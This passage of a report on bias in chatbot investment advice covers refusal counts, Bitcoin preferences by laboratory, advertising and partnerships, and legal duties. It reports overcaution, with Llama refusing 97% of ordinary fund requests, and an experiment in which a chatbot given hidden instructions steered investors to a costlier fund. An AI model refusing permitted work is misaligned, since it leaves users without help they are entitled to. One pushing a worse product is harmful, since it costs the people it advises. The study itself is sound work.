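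In another task, the models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and produced a score meant to predict capital spending. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after training on harmlessness alone, and to 0.001 after training on all three qualities. Training on any one quality improved the predictions, but after training on all three, the score on its own no longer had a statistically significant link to later spending. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that some alignment helps but too much leads to underinvestment.

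The researchers tested one small model, using their own training, so the effect could be much weaker in a commercial chatbot. Greater caution also doesn't explain a preference for one company, since it gives no reason to favour Vanguard's S&P 500 fund over Fidelity's. It should normally mean a smaller share for Bitcoin.

### Refusals in the audit

Zhi and colleagues suspect that alignment training caused the refusals in their audit. They sent each of the seven models 81,000 requests, and the table shows how many each model refused.

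| Model | Stocks | Funds | Coins | Savings accounts | Mixed portfolios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80 | 14 | 2 | 140 | 19 | 255 |
| GPT-4o | 4,997 | 911 | 534 | 980 | 3 | 7,425 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 4,388 | 1,761 | 10,833 | 542 | 0 | 17,524 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20,165 | 23,917 | 2,566 | 3,828 | 1,011 | 51,487 |
| Qwen-Plus | 10 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 106 |
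| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini's refusals look like caution about risky assets, but Llama's and GPT-4o's do not. Gemini refused 44% of coin requests and only 7% of fund requests. Llama refused 97% of fund requests and 10% of coin requests, even though most funds are much less risky than most coins. GPT-4o refused at least a fifth of stock requests and only 2% of coin requests. Perhaps questions about stocks and funds look more like the regulated work of a financial adviser, which developers may have taught these models to avoid.

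The researchers used the same cloud service for Llama and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek refused only once, so a filter that the service applied to all its models can't be the cause of Llama's refusals.

#### What remains of Llama's fund answers

Llama apparently received 24,750 fund requests, so its 23,917 refusals leave 833 answers, or 3.4%. The refusals in the table add up to exactly 76,845, the number of answers the researchers discarded, so they discarded none for other reasons.

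If the 833 answers were independent, the margin of error for a share near 40% would be about three percentage points. But they include repeats and could come from as few as 167 different requests. A bigger problem is that Llama refused the other requests, so the answers are not a random sample. It may, for example, have answered mainly when the user mentioned no crisis or wanted a particular style of fund.

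Llama was the only one of the seven models to give Vanguard a smaller share of the money (24%) than its market share. But that figure covers only the few requests Llama answered, which may be unusual, so it is poor evidence that Llama escaped the bias. If a refusal counts as recommending nothing, Llama directed only 0.8% of the money in all its fund requests to Vanguard, compared with 38% for DeepSeek.

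Refusing often did not make Llama's remaining answers narrow. It named 95 fund managers in 833 answers, while Gemini named 12 in about 23,000.

Refusals can also harm users. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health advice, argues that models should consider context and avoid excessive caution in any situation. Someone who gets no answer about cheap index funds may leave long-term savings in cash or ask a less careful source.

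### When coins are one option among four

When Zhi and colleagues let the models divide money among four types of investment, all seven gave cryptocurrencies the smallest share. Gemini had refused many requests for cryptocurrencies alone, but it refused none of its 2,250 mixed requests, where it could be cautious by putting most of the money elsewhere. Llama still refused 45% of its mixed requests.

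Alignment training could explain the small share for cryptocurrency, but there are simpler explanations. None of the imagined investors liked risk. Many human advisers would give such people little cryptocurrency, and a model could have learned to do the same from ordinary financial writing. GPT-3.5-Turbo also put the most money into stocks, so alignment training evidently did not make every model choose the safest option.

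### Differences between laboratories

The largest reported differences between developers come from the study in which models acted as independent agents choosing money. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models* gives these shares of answers that chose Bitcoin:

| Laboratory | Models | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 68.0% | 23.8% to 91.3% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 51.7% | 32.1% to 59.5% |
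| Google | 5 | 43.0% | 31.0% to 55.2% |
| xAI | 5 | 39.2% | 27.4% to 53.6% |
| MiniMax | 5 | 34.9% | 26.2% to 53.2% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 25.9% | 17.1% to 37.3% |

GPT-5 Mini had the lowest figure. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's press release, *Study* (2026), incorrectly lists GPT-5.2's 18.3% as the lowest.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute says the gap between laboratories was wider than any gap between types of question, and takes this as a sign that training data and alignment matter more than a model's architecture. Its own figures contradict the first claim. Bitcoin's share differed by 42 percentage points between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but it was 48 points higher for questions about saving than for questions about settlement.

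Its claim that Bitcoin's share rose with each Claude generation depends on which models it compares. The series starts with two Haiku models, Anthropic's smallest, then switches to the larger Sonnet and Opus. Within each model line, the share goes up and down.

| Line | Share choosing Bitcoin, by version |
|---|---|
| Haiku | 41.3% (3), 82.1% (3.5), 23.8% (4.5) |
| Sonnet | 61.5% (3.5), 65.9% (3.7), 89.7% (4), 88.5% (4.5), 52.0% (4.6) |
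| Opus | 73.0% (4), 69.8% (4.1), 91.3% (4.5), 76.6% (4.6) |

Haiku 4.5's Bitcoin share was low partly because the model often declined to answer or dropped the role of an agent, and 37% of its answers fell into no category. Among the rest, Bitcoin's share was 38%, still less than half of Haiku 3.5's.

#### Three possible causes

These differences could come from the training text, because laboratories collect different text and newer models usually learn from more recent pages. They could also come from alignment training, which could, for example, make some models more willing to play the independent agent, whose instructions leaned toward Bitcoin.

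The mix of models also affects the averages. The newest Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in the study average 51%, well below Anthropic's overall average of 68%. But the mix probably can't explain the whole gap with OpenAI, since even the OpenAI model that chose Bitcoin most often did so less often than 11 of the 12 Claude models.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 0324 offer a better comparison because they were built on the same base model and so share most of their early training text. R1 chose Bitcoin in 32.1% of answers and V3 0324 in 56.0%, which suggests that later training can change the preference considerably. But R1's later training taught it to reason at length before answering, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training in caution or ethics.

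In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu suggests that similar alignment training could explain why two Claude models both ranked Bitcoin low as reliable money but first as a ten-year holding, but did not test this. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same, so the pattern isn't unique to Anthropic's models. In Wu's test with descriptions of the assets, however, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Bitcoin higher as reliable money than the other eight models did. Whether a difference between laboratories appears can therefore depend on how the test is set up.

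### Telling a model to be fair

Developers and users can also try to change recommendations with an instruction. Zhi and colleagues tested four instructions on a sample of 1,000 requests, repeating each request five times. The table shows the change in the Gini index for investment amounts. A negative number means the recommendations became less concentrated.

| Instruction | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
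|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | −0.02 | −0.09 (Llama) | +0.04 (DeepSeek) |
| Treat each group fairly | −0.05 | −0.17 (Gemini) | +0.05 (DeepSeek) |
| Answer quickly | 0.00 | −0.05 (Gemini) | +0.03 (DeepSeek) |
| "You are a fair recommender system" | −0.01 | −0.08 (Gemini) | +0.02 (Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek) |

Across all models and instructions, the index fell by an average of only 0.02. The instruction to treat each group fairly lowered it by 0.13 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.17 for Gemini, but had no effect on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's index rose under all four instructions.

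The instruction comes from work on social bias, where "group" means a group of people. A model could follow it by recommending the same Vanguard fund to men and women, and still favor Vanguard over other companies. An instruction that mentioned fund companies or coins might work better.

The smallest changes could be due to chance, since the researchers don't report how much the index varies between identical runs. They also combine all types of investment into one figure per model, so the fall in Gemini's index could have come from savings accounts while Vanguard's share stayed the same. They discarded 19% of the answers in this test, compared with 14% in the main audit, and don't say whether any instruction made the models refuse more often. A change in refusals could move the index by changing which requests it covers.

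#### Whether a lower index means better advice

A lower Gini index can mean better, worse or equally good advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model divides $10,000 among Vanguard, Fidelity and a third manager. The first two charge 0.03% a year and the third charges 0.60%.

| | Vanguard | Fidelity | Expensive manager | Gini index | Yearly fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $7,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 0.40 | $8.70 |
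| More to Fidelity | $4,500 | $4,500 | $1,000 | 0.23 | $8.70 |
| More to the expensive manager | $5,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 | 0.23 | $17.25 |

Both changes lower the index by the same amount. Moving money to Fidelity reduces provider bias at no cost to the user, while moving it to the expensive manager nearly doubles the fees.

The index can also fall if a model stops naming rare products. Gemini named 1,269 banks in the main audit, and an instruction that cut the list to a few dozen could make its recommendations look more equal even though it recommended fewer banks.

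Spreading money more evenly across coins could harm investors. Llama had the lowest index for coins, and Zhi and colleagues describe it as performing best, but it put nearly 5% of the money into BUSD, a discontinued stablecoin.

To find out whether an instruction improves advice, researchers would have to record the fees and risks of the recommended products along with the index. They could also test a more specific instruction, such as one asking the model to list equivalent funds from several companies and the fee for each. A user could then see that Vanguard's fund is one of several nearly identical choices.

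## Payment, partnerships and conflicts of interest

None of the studies described so far documents a fund manager or cryptocurrency firm paying for a recommendation. Zhi and colleagues raise the possibility, as does Tim de Silva in an interview with Blumberg, but neither source gives an example.

Payment also doesn't explain the audit's results well. Vanguard came first in models from six developers in the US and China, so it would have had to pay all six, or pay some while the others copied the preference by accident. Bitcoin has no issuer that could pay, although exchanges and large holders gain from demand for it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Zhi and colleagues also wrote their own system prompt, so a sponsor's instruction in a public app would not have affected the answers they collected.

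A secret deal would be hard to detect, however. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether a developer has adjusted answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or the later training.

### Five routes from money to an answer

| Route | Who pays | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement | A company pays the developer | A marked box near the answer |
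| Paid placement | A company pays the developer | What looks like an ordinary recommendation |
| In-chat service | The company and the developer make a deal, with or without a fee | The company's name when the chatbot uses its service |
| A seller's own chatbot | The seller pays for the chatbot | The seller's brand |
| Planted content | A company pays writers, websites or marketing firms | A recommendation, perhaps with a link |

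The developer isn't paid for planted content and may not know about it. A fund manager could, for example, pay for a dozen "best index funds" articles that put its own fund first, and hope that chatbots find them in web searches. A developer's promise to keep advertisers out of its answers doesn't protect users from this. The developer would instead have to judge which websites to trust.

### Advertising in ChatGPT, Google's AI products and Claude

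OpenAI shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, usually in a labelled box below the answer. It says that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses. By default, the model can't see which ad the user gets.

The conversation affects which ad appears. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which their products may be relevant, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*. If several ads qualify, OpenAI ranks them by factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids. A broker could therefore pay to appear under an answer about index funds without changing the answer itself.

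OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, restricts financial advertising. In the US, OpenAI may approve ads from banks, insurers, brokerages, investing services and financial planners case by case. Elsewhere, it prohibits financial ads unless it has approved them. The policy bans ads for "alternative investments", with bullion as the example, but doesn't mention cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency exchange might count as an investing service or as a seller of alternative investments, so it is unclear from the written rules whether one could advertise.

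These rules have loosened since the launch. In April 2026, OpenAI ended its blanket ban on ads in conversations about financial advice, though it still excludes conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. A spokesperson later said the company wasn't widely including ads in financial conversations, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that OpenAI's original announcement still ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics".

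OpenAI had 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 60,000 two weeks earlier, according to MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the marketing-software company SE Ranking sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in July and got ads on 26% of them. SE Ranking sells ad tracking, and its prompts were about shopping and services, so the rate for ordinary money questions could be much lower.

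Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions* that ChatGPT ads already bring in more than 1% of finance conversions at the company that owns the comparison site BestMoney. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as an application for an account. OpenAI requires advertisers that pass customers on to other companies to disclose that they do so.

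OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. If a broker ran one, its answers would presumably favour the broker, and the separation between ads and ChatGPT's own answers would offer users little protection once they had clicked.

Google puts labelled ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October it announced that it would extend them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, according to Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. Google may also put ads in its separate Gemini app. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, describes a Google DeepMind job listing that reveals plans for ads based on users' conversations.

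Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, it rules out sponsored links beside the conversation, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. It argues that even ads shown separately from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to keep people chatting longer. It says it will explain why if it ever needs to revisit the decision.

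### Partnerships with financial companies

Rijo (2026), in *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe*, reports that by September 2026 Google had named 27 outside partners whose services users can connect to Gemini, including the credit-reporting company Experian. A connected service can benefit its owner even if nobody pays for recommendations. If a chatbot could open an account at only one broker, many users would probably choose that broker for convenience.

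Anthropic has partners in finance too, despite its promise about ads. *Should you trust AI to manage your money?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in February Anthropic announced a partnership with LPL Financial, which serves tens of thousands of financial advisers and institutions. Anthropic also has deals for data from S&P Global, Morningstar and PitchBook. Roberts does not report that any of these companies pays to have Claude recommend a fund.

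A data deal could still affect which funds a chatbot recommends. A chatbot that looked up Morningstar's ratings, which favour Vanguard's funds, might recommend Vanguard more often. Vanguard would then benefit from a deal between two other companies, though the advice might also improve.

The conflict of interest is more obvious when the seller runs the chatbot. Fidelity's customer assistant, Freya, answers questions about personal finance and states that its responses aren't advice, according to Roberts. Customers would expect it to cover Fidelity's funds best, but it's harder to say whether they take Fidelity's interest in selling them into account when they choose a fund.

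### A chatbot told to promote the worse fund

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) of the University of Bayreuth tested whether a chatbot with a hidden or disclosed interest can persuade people to choose a worse fund. They recruited participants online in April and May 2026, and the final sample had 3,700 people.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth 25 pence per period. They first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, with the rest going into an account that paid no interest. The fund's index rose 30% with a probability of 70% and fell 10% otherwise. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index:

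- Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

If x is the amount invested per period, β the purchase fee and α the final percentage fee, the investor gets

(x − β)(1 − α) × G

where G depends only on how the index moves. Since G is the same for both providers, one provider always pays more, whatever happens to the market. Provider A is better when

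0.91(x − 2) > 0.97(x − 6)

which means any amount below about 66.7 units. At 100 units, B gives 91.18 × G and A gives 89.18 × G.

This makes a bad recommendation easy to identify. An investor who picks the worse provider pays more for the same fund, and a different attitude to risk can't justify the choice.

#### The treatments

One group of 300 investors chose without advice. Three groups of 600 could chat with an adviser, and the researchers randomly chose which provider the adviser should promote in each of these groups.

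- **Neutral chatbot:** OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, presented simply as an AI adviser. The investors didn't know that it had instructions to promote one provider.
- **Bank chatbot:** the same model, presented as a service from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which choice triggered it.
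- **Lay adviser:** another participant, who could earn the same £2.50. Investors knew about this bonus in equally general terms.

A smaller group of 200 investors chatted with people who said they worked as financial advisers. The researchers gave the chatbot no particular arguments to use. When they asked GPT-5 mini which provider was better, without telling it to promote one, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests.

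#### The results

The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better provider. Without advice, 63.7% did.

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

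The neutral chatbot reduced the share of good choices by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse provider. Most conversations were short, and investors most often sent just one message. The chatbots had a clearly stronger effect than the lay advisers. Their advantage over the professionals was smaller and less certain, and it was not statistically significant when both promoted the worse provider.

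Chatbot promotion also affected people who tended to choose well on their own. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better provider without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of those who chose well without advice may have used the rule of thumb of picking the lower percentage fee, which led to the better provider for them. That rule gives the wrong answer for people who invested less. Only 28.1% of them picked the better provider without advice, compared with at least 74% when a chatbot promoted it.

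The stakes were tiny, which may have made people more willing to trust the chatbot. Choosing the worse provider cost someone investing the full 100 units an average of about 22 units over the six periods, or less than 6 pence. People choosing a retirement fund might check the fees more carefully.

#### Disclosure and other remedies

Telling investors about the bank's interest did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. This is evidence against relying on a general warning, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the bank chatbot differed from the neutral one in both its label and the warning. Any extra trust in a bank could have offset suspicion about its bonus. The researchers also didn't test a more specific warning, such as "your bank earns more if you choose Provider A".

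Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro on other kinds of products, in which explicit sponsorship labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

Under a proposed check called a dominance screen, if two products offer the same benefits but one never pays the client more and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it can document a reason specific to that client. Its proposers haven't tested it. The screen would flag an expensive S&P 500 fund when a cheap one was available, but it would let a chatbot always recommend a Vanguard fund over an equally cheap Fidelity fund, since neither is worse for the user.

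Customer ratings would be a weaker safeguard, because even badly advised customers were fairly satisfied. On a five-point scale, investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 on average when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A firm that waited for complaints would therefore miss most of the harm.

### Chatbots that recommend AI

Developers would have an interest in persuading people to invest in AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for five ranked recommendations on investments, careers, fields of study and start-ups. AI appeared in 41% of the investment lists, compared with 75% of lists overall, and it usually came first when it appeared.

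The investment figure covers 275 lists, given in response to five questions, each in five wordings, about the "top" or "most promising" sectors, themes and the like "right now". In 2026, many human commentators would have named AI too. Trabelsi and colleagues accept that nobody can say how often AI should appear in such a list, so they call the result prominence and reserve "bias" for tests with a benchmark.

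One such test compared the models' salary estimates with official US records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI-related one, the estimates rose by about 10%, although the real difference in pay was under 3%. This is good evidence that models' outputs are too favorable to AI.

This optimism about AI still doesn't show that developers are acting out of self-interest. Enthusiastic articles about AI in the training text could produce it, and so could alignment training that rewards ambitious-sounding answers. Developers also earn nothing directly from an inflated salary estimate, and investing in "AI" would often mean buying shares in a developer's suppliers or competitors. A better test of motive would be whether each developer's model favours that developer and its partners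 over rivals.

### Duties to disclose and to advise fairly

The law generally regulates financial advice according to what a firm does, regardless of whether a person or a machine writes the advice. Greubel and colleagues set out the main rules in the US and the EU.

In the US, firms covered by the Investment Advisers Act have a fiduciary duty to serve their clients' interests. Brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. Disclosure alone doesn't satisfy the regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would not be in the customer's best interest.

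These duties don't apply to a company that offers a general chatbot and is neither an adviser nor a broker. It is less clear whether giving personal answers about funds could make the company an adviser. The Investment Advisers Act exempts publishers of impersonal advice, but that exemption fits a newspaper better than a chatbot that asks for the user's age and savings.

Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933 applies whether or not the publisher is an adviser. It prohibits publicising a security in return for payment from its issuer, underwriter or dealer without disclosing the payment and its amount. A fund manager's secret payment for a place in ChatGPT's answers would probably break this rule. The rule would not normally cover Bitcoin, which US regulators don't treat as a security.

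In the EU, a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on a person's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice under the MiFID II directive. The firm responsible must then act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts of interest, and consider whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs. Recommending a company that provides investment services, without naming a product, may not count as advice. GPT-5.2's suggestion to open an account at Fidelity, Vanguard or Schwab and its many answers that named no particular fund might therefore fall outside these rules.

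The EU's AI Act adds little protection against these conflicts of interest. Since August 2026 it has generally required that users be told they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests the AI serves. Its ban on manipulative AI applies only when strict conditions are met, including significant harm, and its list of high-risk uses does not mention personal investment advice.

In the UK, a business generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to advise people on buying particular investments. Authorised firms must also follow the regulator's Consumer Duty, which requires them to work toward good outcomes for ordinary customers. General information about types of investment normally needs no authorisation, so much of what a chatbot tells people falls outside these rules. Separate rules restrict how unauthorised firms promote investments, and these have covered most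 cryptocurrencies since October 2023. A paid recommendation for a coin could therefore be an illegal promotion even if it wasn't regulated advice.

New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez told Roberts that her Chatbot Liability Bill would let people sue over unlicensed financial advice, but only if the chatbot had presented itself as a financial professional. The bill presumably wouldn't cover a chatbot that named Vanguard but said it wasn't an adviser.

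### How an audit could detect payment

An audit could send a chatbot the same questions before and after its developer makes a deal, and compare how often it names the new partner. A rise alone would prove little, because news about the deal or a cut in the partner's fees could have the same effect. The researchers should therefore ask rival chatbots the same questions on the same days:

effect = (D₂ − D₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

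The estimated effect of a deal is the change in how often the developer's chatbot recommends the partner, minus the change in how often rivals' chatbots do. Suppose that after the deal, a broker's recommendation frequency rises from 20% to 32% in the developer's chatbot and from 20% to 24% in the others (invented figures). The estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points.

Detecting small effects would take many answers. For a product that appears in about 30% of answers, reliably detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,300 independent answers from before the change and 1,300 from after. Comparing that change with a rival chatbot's takes about 2,600 answers per chatbot in each period. Repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one.

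An audit could reuse the requests that Zhi and colleagues published, but it should add questions that the chatbot can answer without naming any brand. A payment might make a chatbot mention brands more often, and questions that require it to name one would hide that effect. Pairs of nearly identical index funds would be especially useful, as they are in tests of media coverage.

The audit could also compare different versions of the same service:

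- If the partner's share rises in the public app but not through the programming interface, the app's hidden instructions are a likely cause.
- If it rises only when web search is on, planted content or news coverage is more likely.
- If it rises everywhere at the moment the developer releases a new model, the cause is probably in the training, though this could be new text rather than a deal.

OpenAI lets users on the Free plan turn ads off in exchange for lower usage limits and fewer features, which allows a further test. Researchers could set up many new Free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and compare the text of the answers, excluding the ads themselves. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the two groups should get the same recommendations, apart from chance differences and any effect of the reduced features. The test would not detect a deal that affected every account.

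The before-and-after audit needs answers collected before the deal, and companies don't always announce deals in advance. Researchers would therefore have to collect and store answers regularly, perhaps every week. OpenAI publishes a dated list of changes to its ad policies, which gives outsiders some events to test, such as the April change on financial conversations. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads, so outside researchers can evidently study the public app at that scale.

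Even if a chatbot recommended a partner's products much more often after a deal, that wouldn't prove that the partner had paid for the increase. The deal might have given the chatbot better data about those products, or the developer might have altered the model's internal activity for some other reason. Settling the question would require seeing the contract and the developer's instructions, which a regulator or a court can demand but a researcher usually can't.
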